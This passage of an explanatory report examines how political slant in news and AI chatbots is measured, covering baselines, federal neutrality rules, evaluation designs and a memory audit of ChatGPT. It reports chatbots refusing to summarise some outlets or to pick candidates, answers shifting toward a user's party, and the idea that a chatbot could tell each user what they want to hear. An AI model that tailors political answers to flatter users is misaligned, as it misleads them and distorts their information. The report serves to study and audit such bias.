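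Another way to find the centre is to use the public's complaints of bias. Groseclose and Milyo describe an argument by the economist James Hamilton, who noted that people see more bias in news that is further from their own views. In the surveys he studied, conservatives complained of bias more than liberals did, which suggests that the news was closer to liberals' views. Zero would be the point where both sides complain equally. This assumes that both sides are equally quick to complain, which may not be true if one party's politicians attack the press more often.

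### Countries with several parties

Congress is a convenient yardstick because its two parties now vote and talk very differently. In a parliament with strict party discipline, votes may separate the government from the opposition more clearly than the left from the right. Researchers can instead use experts' ratings of the parties, as Chen and colleagues did when they had models vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions. Party manifestos can replace floor speeches. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 2003 study by Laver, Benoit and Garry that applied similar text-analysis methods to politicians' platforms.

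Most of the newspaper index would work with these substitutes, since it fits a line for each phrase against a continuous measure of ideology. Only the method for choosing phrases would have to change, because its chi-squared formula compares two groups.

The zero point is harder to replace. Suppose that experts rate five parties on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| Party | Position | Share of seats |
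|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | 5% |
| B | −6 | 5% |
| C | −4 | 10% |
| D | +2 | 45% |
| E | +5 | 35% |

The average party is at −2.2, but the average member of parliament is at about +1.6. A model with a score of 0 leans right compared with the parties and left compared with the members. Weighting by seats makes more sense if the aim is to represent voters. Giving every party equal weight may suit a voter guide that has to treat them all alike. The Icelandic audit of citations based its zero on the population's news habits instead of parties' positions.

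### The slant that sells best

Gentzkow and Shapiro state that their index can compare newspapers with one another, but not with a benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting. They instead compared newspapers' actual slant with the slant that would earn them the most money. A large gap between the two would suggest that owners, politicians or journalists were pulling the news away from what readers wanted.

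They therefore had to estimate what readers wanted. They had circulation figures by zip code for 290 newspapers, and they used political donations to estimate how Republican each zip code was. Within the same market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes where more of the donors gave to Republicans. In their model, the value of a newspaper to a household is

u = q − γ(y − y*)² + a random term.

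Here y is the newspaper's slant and y* is the slant that people in the household's zip code prefer, which is further right in more Republican areas. The number γ measures how much readers dislike a mismatch, and q covers everything else that affects the paper's appeal in that zip code. In the model, a newspaper earns the same margin on every copy, so the most profitable slant is the one that sells the most copies.

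The most profitable slant averaged 0.460 across the newspapers, and their actual slant averaged 0.473. The average paper was therefore to the right of its most profitable position by about a third of the standard deviation between papers. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that newspapers as a group had no economically significant bias relative to this benchmark.

A newspaper is at zero on this benchmark when its slant matches what its readers want, even if it isn't politically neutral. A left-leaning paper in a Democratic city can be at zero, and so can a right-leaning paper whose readers want that slant. The benchmark can therefore detect a newspaper that ignores its readers' preferences, but not one that slants its news to satisfy them.

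The method also suits local newspapers much better than chatbots. Gentzkow and Shapiro treated each newspaper as a local monopoly, which was reasonable because few had a competitor in the same city. They excluded the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, USA Today and the Christian Science Monitor from this analysis because they had no clear local market. A chatbot sold nationally has no clear local market either. Its developer may know how many people use it in each zip code, but there are only a few major chatbots, and they differ in price and ability as well as slant, so it would be hard to tell which difference attracted the users.

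Competition would complicate the calculation further, because the most profitable slant for one chatbot may depend on the slant of the others. Groseclose and Milyo cite a model by Mullainathan and Shleifer in which outlets that compete on price move away from the centre. A company might therefore profit by serving only conservatives, as Gab tries to do with Arya.

Most people probably don't choose a chatbot for its politics, so γ may be close to zero. Profits would then hardly change with slant, and the most profitable position would be too poorly defined to serve as a baseline. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also give each user a different answer. If users reward agreement, the most profitable chatbot would tell each of them what they want to hear, and it would have zero slant by this benchmark. In a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, respondents from both parties preferred unslanted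 answers, which gives some reason for optimism, but they weren't choosing a product to pay for.

### Ordinary English

Rozado suggested that Democrats in Congress may use more everyday phrases than Republicans. If so, the fair baseline would be what people normally write for the same purpose.

A researcher could test this with a matched human corpus by giving the model's prompts to equal numbers of Democratic and Republican writers, asking for answers of the same length and style, and scoring everything with the same index. Suppose the Democrats' answers average −0.30 and the Republicans' −0.06, where negative numbers mean vocabulary closer to that of Democrats in Congress. The midpoint is −0.18, so a model that scores −0.20 is almost exactly halfway between the two groups. If the midpoint were close to 0, ordinary English couldn't explain the model's score.

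Existing text can serve as the zero point, but it may reflect its authors' slant. For example, Koch and Posztos's comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia shows how the two encyclopedias differ, but not which is closer to neutral. Recruiting writers from both parties avoids this problem but costs more.

### The average news outlet

In *Machine-Learning media bias* (2021), D'Alonzo and Tegmark built a scale without any politicians. They downloaded about three million articles that 100 news sources published in 2019 and 2020, removed direct quotations and sorted the articles by topic. For each topic, they counted how often each outlet used certain phrases. They then looked for a few numbers per phrase and per outlet that could reproduce all the counts. In the version that usually fitted best, the expected number of times outlet j uses phrase i is

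exp(w₀U_i0V_j0 + w₁U_i1V_j1 + w₂U_i2V_j2).

The U's describe the phrase, the V's describe the outlet, and the w's set the strength of each term. Term 0 mostly captures how common each phrase is and how much each outlet publishes. The other two terms place each outlet on a map.

On many topics, one direction of the map matched the usual left-right ratings of the outlets, although the calculation hadn't used them. In articles about Black Lives Matter, for example, the right-wing site PJ Media used the word "riots" 0.97 times per article and the New York Times 0.02 times. Outlets' positions on this topic and on abortion had a correlation of 0.90.

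The procedure sets zero on each topic's map to the average position of the outlets in the sample. If 80 outlets average 0 and a researcher adds 20 right-wing sites that average +1.5, the new average is 0.3. An outlet that was at +0.1 is now 0.2 to the left of zero, although its text is the same. Researchers don't have to judge which phrases are left-wing, but the zero point depends on which outlets they include. D'Alonzo and Tegmark also screened the phrases by hand for relevance.

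The map's other direction separates outlets that usually accept the claims of governments and large companies from those that challenge them. On military spending, CNN is next to Fox News and the conservative National Review. The left-wing Canary and the American Conservative both write about the "military industrial complex", a phrase that CNN and Fox hardly use. A chatbot could score zero on the left-right direction and still be far from zero on this one. A scale based on the differences between Democrats and Republicans would miss such a lean if both parties shared it.

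A position near zero can also hide opposite leans. The American Conservative is on the right on abortion and immigration but on the left on foreign intervention, so its average is close to neutral. Like other phrase counts, the method can't distinguish approval from criticism. It places the socialist magazine Jacobin on the right because Jacobin and right-wing outlets both often use the word "socialism".

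### The facts of the case

Groseclose and Milyo explain why giving each side the same number of arguments or stories fails as a zero point when the evidence favors one side. For example, a newspaper that ran equal numbers of good and bad stories about the economy under President Clinton was unbiased only if the economy was average. If the economy was better than average, equal numbers made it look worse than it was, which is a conservative slant.

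One design sets zero at the point where the same economic figures get the same treatment under either party. It is credited to John Lott and Kevin Hassett, who studied headlines about economic statistics in 2004. They recorded whether each headline was positive or negative, then used the official figures to account for how good the news was. Nine of the ten large newspapers they examined were more likely to print a negative headline when the president was a Republican.

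This baseline needs no reference speakers and doesn't change with elections. But it requires the researcher to account for every legitimate reason to write a gloomier headline. An impartial editor might describe 3 percent growth differently if it followed a year of 5 percent growth under one president and a recession under the other.

The approach is hard to extend beyond subjects with regular statistics. Groseclose and Milyo think a standard based on all the relevant facts would be a better ideal for journalists than the one they used, but perhaps impossible to apply. For think tanks alone, a researcher would have to decide which of hundreds or thousands were too obscure for a reporter to call. For a chatbot, the facts are a good baseline for questions such as whether unemployment fell last year, but not for whether the government should ban abortion, because people who agree on the facts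 can still disagree about that.

### The source document

When a model summarises an article, the article itself can serve as the baseline, and slant is the change from article to summary. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues tested the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Each browser summarised the same 13,777 political articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary from −2 (very left) to +2 (very right). The averages in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

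| Text | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | −0.019 |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | −0.063 |
| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | −0.004 |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | −0.007 |

All three browsers produced more neutral text than the articles contained. On average, Edge's summaries were 0.044 to the left of the articles, while Comet's and Chrome's were slightly to the right. These shifts are tiny on a four-point range. Still, Chrome's summaries were a little left of GPT-5.2's neutral point and a little right of the articles, so the direction of their slant depends on the baseline.

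Edge moved left because it made 53 percent of right-leaning articles more neutral, but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no such gap. Xia and colleagues noticed that Edge introduced its text as a "neutral" summary for 6.6 percent of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9 percent of those favourable to Democrats. This suggests that something in Edge's system responds to pro-Republican content, although the cause can't be determined from the study.

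Another asymmetry appeared in all three browsers, which toned down 41 percent of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23 percent of those that opposed them. This difference may come from the articles themselves rather than from political slant in the browsers. In a sample of 20 articles, Xia and colleagues found that praise often came from framing, which a summary can easily drop. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so a faithful summary had to keep it.

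The figures for how many slanted articles became more neutral are probably too high. GPT-5.2's ratings of slant matched a human's 80 percent of the time in a validation sample. If it wrongly rates a neutral article as right-leaning and then rates the summary correctly, the browser seems to have removed a slant that was never there. This error can't explain why Edge differs from the other browsers, because they all summarised the same articles. The totals in the table avoid this problem because they include every article. They show a much smaller change for Comet, which made about a fifth of slanted articles more neutral but also wrote slanted summaries of hundreds of neutral ones.

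The source article is a cleaner baseline than the others because it determines the summary's topic and events, so neither can account for a difference in slant between the two texts. An error in the judge's neutral point also cancels out if it affects both texts equally, though GPT-5.2 might score a short, formal summary differently from a long article.

The main limitation is that most answers have no source document. The baseline can't be used to evaluate a reply to an open question about gun control, or a news digest's choice of which articles to summarise. It also leaves out requests that a model declines. Xia and colleagues dropped the right-wing site Breitbart and the financial blog ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. If a browser refuses to summarise one side's outlets more often, this measure misses the slant its users see.

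Zero change in slant is not always the goal either, because a faithful summary of a one-sided article is also one-sided. A user who wants to know what a columnist argued needs that kind of summary, but someone who wants to know what happened may prefer a more neutral one.

Researchers can extend the method to several documents by giving the model a balanced set. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal proportions of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, so a proportional summary would be one-third of each. Centrist content made up 4 to 22 percent of the output. Right-leaning content made up 38 to 66 percent for most models, the opposite of the usual finding about chatbots. Measuring the original articles with the same method would show whether the models changed the mix or the method rarely classifies text as centrist.

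### One score against three baselines

Suppose a model summarises several hundred news articles about economic policy, and a phrase index gives the summaries an average score of −0.10. Negative scores are to the left, and 0 is the midpoint between the two parties in Congress. A researcher uses the same index to score the original articles and a sample of news outlets.

| Baseline | Its score | Model's score relative to it | Verdict |
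|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the parties in Congress | 0.00 | −0.10 | Leans left |
| Average news outlet | −0.06 | −0.04 | Leans slightly left |
| Source articles | −0.18 | +0.08 | Leans right |

All three verdicts are correct. The model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans', and its summaries are to the right of the original articles. A second model that summarised the same articles and scored −0.05 would be 0.05 to the right of the first on every row. If it had summarised different articles, measuring each model against its own source articles could reverse their order, so a ranking is reliable only when both models have the same task.

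### The federal neutrality rule

The US government now requires political neutrality from AI systems that it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply them. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

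The memo defines neutrality without giving a metric, baseline or threshold. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A slant index can't detect intent. A model that unintentionally leans left because of its training data might satisfy the rule for developers and still not be a neutral tool. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, but the memo's minimum requirements are only documents, such as a usage policy, and a way for users to report problems.

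A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) comes closer to a measurable standard. Under the clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behaviour. Contractors have to test for bias and correct it at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. But the clause doesn't set a zero point or pass mark either. With the invented scores above, a contractor could use the source articles as the zero point to show that its model doesn't lean left, while an official who used Congress as the zero point could find that it does.

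Other agencies have adopted their own rules. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a General Services Administration draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some changes that industry groups had requested, and the language took effect on October 19 (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued guidance the same week (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

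Both Vought's memo and the Energy Department's clause mention tests with prompt pairs, in which two requests differ only in political side. An evaluator might ask a model to assess a Democratic senator's record and then a Republican's. Zero on such a test means equal treatment, so the evaluator doesn't need a left-right scale. But if one senator has been convicted of fraud and the other hasn't, accurate answers will differ, and a model that treated both alike would violate the truth-seeking principle. The evaluator has to choose pairs with similar facts or account for the differences, as Lott and Hassett did with economic statistics.

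## How prompts, topics and users move the result

The baseline sets the zero point, but a language model's score also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. The score is an average over the prompt set, so a different mix of topics can reverse its direction. A hypothetical model that scores −0.4 (left) on climate policy and +0.2 (right) on gun control averages −0.25 if three-quarters of the prompts are about climate, but +0.05 if three-quarters are about guns.

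Five things can change a model's output. The first is the topic. The second is wording that differs without changing the request's politics, as in "What is the estate tax?" and "Explain the estate tax". The third is a political slant in the request, as in "Why does the government tax grieving families?" The fourth is the context, which may include information about the user or a system prompt, a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation. The fifth is random variation. Sending each request a hundred times averages out the random variation but doesn't remove the effects of the other four.

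### Which topics count, and how much

Anthropic's test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives every topic equal weight, though the company acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. Another option is to weight them by how often people ask about them.

Those weights can change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports Election Day figures of about 10 percent and more than 5 percent. The share of political conversations that were about elections therefore rose from about a tenth to about half. A score weighted by use could have changed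 over those weeks even if the model had stayed the same.

Equal weights avoid this problem, but then a topic that people rarely ask about counts as much as immigration. If researchers publish a result for each topic, readers can apply the weights that suit their own question.

### Requests that already lean

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how the company's models respond to loaded questions. OpenAI's researchers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates. In each set of five, one question is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and two are emotionally charged. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question includes the claim that the country "is being invaded" and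 a call for the military.

GPT-5 thinking graded the answers and was also one of the tested models. The grading instructions list five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a dispute, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones.

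An answer that amplifies a conservative's anger gets the same penalty as one that amplifies a liberal's, so these scores can't place GPT-5 on a left-right scale. OpenAI did find that charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones. The models may be more susceptible to liberal rhetoric, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. The liberal and conservative questions on a topic aren't closely matched. In the charged liberal question on immigration, the user brings up "racist border militarization" and dying children and asks why the country pays for this, whereas in the conservative one the user proposes a policy. Raters from both parties could score how provocative each question is, and the researchers could then compare only questions with similar ratings.

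Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts, such as one requesting an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another requesting an essay defending the Republican alternative. It has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. A model scores well if it answers both prompts in a pair with similar depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence.

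| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so Claude's instructions, which GPT-5 did not have, may explain part of the gap between the two models. Gemini scored well without such instructions.

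Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. On a sample of pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human raters in a similar test agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs, which seems right, since a user who asked for an essay and got a remark about complexity has not received equal treatment.

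GPT-5 was among the least biased models in OpenAI's test and second from last in Anthropic's. The two results are compatible because the prompts differ. Many of Anthropic's prompts are requests for one-sided text, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only when the user hasn't requested it. A model could also get a perfect score on Anthropic's test and still lean left. It might write equally good essays for both parties on request, then favour Democratic arguments when someone asks a neutral question about healthcare. Anthropic's test wouldn't detect this because every pair of prompts consists of two requests from opposing sides.

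Anthropic has repeated the evaluation on later models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October 2026 the company was reporting 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

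The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also tested two Claude models on 36 pairs of its own, using a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is encouraging, but a result of 35 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 86 to 99.5 percent, so it can't distinguish a model with a true rate of 99 percent from one with a rate of 95 percent.

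### What the model knows about the user

Users can slant a request by saying who they are, even when the question is neutral. MIT research on 16 million chatbot answers about an election found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed the models' responses to varying degrees (reported in Fortune, 2025).

ChatGPT may also infer a user's politics from its memory feature, which draws on past conversations to answer new questions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without the user asking. About half contained psychological insights about the user. People may therefore know little about what ChatGPT could take into account when they ask about an election.

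In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) created two politically oriented personas and a neutral one to see how ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions altered its answers. A team at Princeton University instead recruited 160 real ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterms and published its first results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

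The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions from the participants' own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One was whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent every question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

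Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which had used memory, though they might have been able to tell when an answer mentioned the user's job.

The researchers repeated each question in the same setting to separate the effect of memory from random variation. For example, if answers with and without memory differ by 0.6 points on average, but two answers in the same setting already differ by 0.5, memory accounts for only 0.1. In the real data, memory accounted for 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

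The researchers describe this as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but it shows only that memory changes the slant. An answer that moves from −1 to 0 adds as much to the gap as one that moves from 0 to −1. Their other main result is that, with memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point. The evidence for this shift is weaker, with a p-value below 0.05 but not below 0.001.

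These averages are small, but single answers sometimes changed a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to questions about voting advice, both with memory on. The shift was largest for questions about news and seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasised. The team found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026) quotes the finding that answers with memory on were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*

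The audit may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because a model can often see a person's name and approximate location even with memory off. It also covers only one chatbot and 160 volunteers willing to install the extension. All the figures are preliminary. The team reposted them unchanged on November 18 in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), and warned that they may change as the analysis continues.

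If the figures hold up, personalisation matters more for individual users than for a model's average score. When memory moves the answers Democrats get to the left and the answers Republicans get to the right by the same amount, the shifts cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of each. A researcher who tests ChatGPT with memory off could therefore get the average about right and still miss that the two groups are getting different answers.

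### How to spend 3,000 answers

Random variation can be large. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave Gab's Arya each item from two political quizzes three times, and its answers to the same item differed 42.5 percent of the time. Repeating a question reduces this noise, but a researcher with a fixed budget must then test fewer topics or wordings.

Let T be the number of topics, P the number of prompts on each topic, and R the number of times the researcher sends each prompt. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of a model's slant between topics, σ_P the standard deviation between prompts on the same topic, and σ_R the standard deviation between repeats of the same prompt. The standard error of the average score is then

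SE = √(σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(T·P) + σ_R²/(T·P·R)).

Increasing R shrinks only the last term, while increasing T shrinks all three. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.3 between topics, 0.2 between prompts and 0.1 between repeats. Each design uses 3,000 answers.

| Design | Topic term | Prompt term | Repeat term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 topics × 1 prompt × 100 repeats | 0.00300 | 0.00133 | 0.000003 | 0.066 |
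| 30 topics × 10 prompts × 10 repeats | 0.00300 | 0.00013 | 0.000003 | 0.056 |
| 100 topics × 10 prompts × 3 repeats | 0.00090 | 0.00004 | 0.000003 | 0.031 |

The last design has half the error of the first at no extra cost. A hundred repeats barely reduce the error here because the repeat term is tiny in every row. Rozado's 27 policy topics with 30 prompts each would give a standard error of about 0.058 under the same assumptions.

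Treating the 3,000 answers in the first design as independent would give a standard error of about 0.007, a tenth of the true figure. A model with a true score of zero could then easily appear to have a highly significant lean.

The formula treats topics as a random sample from the topics the researcher cares about. But researchers choose them, as OpenAI did from party platforms, and the standard error doesn't account for an unbalanced selection. If the researcher wants to describe only the 30 topics in the test, the topic term drops out, and the standard errors for the first two designs fall to 0.037 and 0.012. The formula also omits the system prompt and the user. If every answer comes from a model without its usual system prompt, all 3,000 may be off by the same amount, and collecting more answers won't reveal the error.

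### Default behaviour and behaviour under pressure

A model's default behaviour is what it writes in response to an ordinary request. Researchers can also pressure the model with a loaded question, a demand to pick a side, or repeated requests after a refusal. When chatbots declined to answer a quiz item, researchers at Brookings told them up to five times to choose one of the options, and most did so after one or two reminders. Peng and colleagues went further and told models to play a character who ignores the usual rules.

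In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. Convovo told the models to name one candidate without hedging, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its picks, and Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

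Convovo sent its requests through the companies' developer interfaces. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI replied that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which is correct for this question.

Even the developer versions often refused to pick a candidate. In the main sample of 479 races, with three attempts at each, 林 counts 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok out of 1,437 answers each. The headline percentages, including the 97 percent for GPT, leave out these refusals, which made up more than a fifth of GPT's answers. As a share of all answers, GPT picked the Democrat 75 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 66 percent of the time, which is still a very large split.

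Grok's behaviour also depended heavily on the setup. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo made both changes at once, so it is unclear which caused the refusals. Search may also have influenced Grok's picks. Bot Mutiny says a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of Grok's answers.

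Measuring a model's default behaviour is the right way to describe what most people read. Anthropic found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01 percent of American conversations, or one in fifty of those about elections. Default behaviour is also what the Energy Department's contract clause covers.

Tests under pressure show how easily someone, including a developer who builds a product without the chat app's instructions, could get partisan text from a model. They also matter where users press for a decision. Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters often know little about the options. But a model's answer under pressure does not necessarily reflect a stable lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told the Brookings researchers that it was choosing an option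 arbitrarily because they insisted.

A single bias score averaged over ordinary and emotionally charged questions doesn't describe how a model responds to either kind. Two-fifths of OpenAI's questions are emotionally charged, a far higher share than in ordinary use. A model with a bias score of 0.05 on ordinary questions and 0.20 on charged ones would average 0.11 on a set with OpenAI's proportions, but about 0.05 if only one question in a hundred were charged.

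OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias. But most of the responses in the sample had nothing to do with politics. If political questions were as common on ChatGPT as on Claude.ai, at most about 0.17 percent of political responses would show such signs. That is still low, but it relies on OpenAI's own grader. Brookings complains that the company has given outsiders no way to reproduce its work and little detail about how it developed its prompts.

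### A procedure for measuring a model

A researcher who wants to compare the slant of several models in ordinary use could proceed as follows.

1. **Draw the prompts from real use where possible.** Outsiders don't have the developers' logs, but they can ask volunteers to donate their questions or, as at Princeton, to send prompts from their own accounts. The researcher should keep loaded questions in their natural proportion and label them, so that readers can see the results with and without them.

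2. **Give every model the same topics.** This makes comparisons much more precise, because a topic that pulls one model to the left will often pull the others too. With 30 topics and the invented standard deviation of 0.3, choosing separate topics for two models adds an error of about 0.077 to the difference between their scores. If they share the topics and their results by topic have a correlation of 0.8, the error falls to about 0.035.

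3. **Vary the wording.** Each topic needs several neutral versions of the request, because even one contested term can shift a model's position, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found. Adding matched left-leaning and right-leaning versions shows how far the model follows the user.

4. **Report the results by topic.** The report should give the number of refusals for each topic alongside the scores, since a model that declines to discuss abortion has no slant score on abortion.

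5. **Record the setup.** This includes the exact model version, the date, the system prompt, the memory setting and whether web search was on. Recording the search setting alone isn't enough, because a model with access to search may not use it. When Anthropic tested more than 200 questions about the midterms in three wordings each, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 percent of the time. The researcher should note for each answer whether the model searched.

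6. **Publish the prompts and the full answers.** Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, points out that researchers usually can't recover what a chatbot wrote in the past. A published score is of little use for comparing this year's models with next year's if nobody kept the text. With the text, other researchers can apply a new phrase list, recruit their own raters or choose another zero point.
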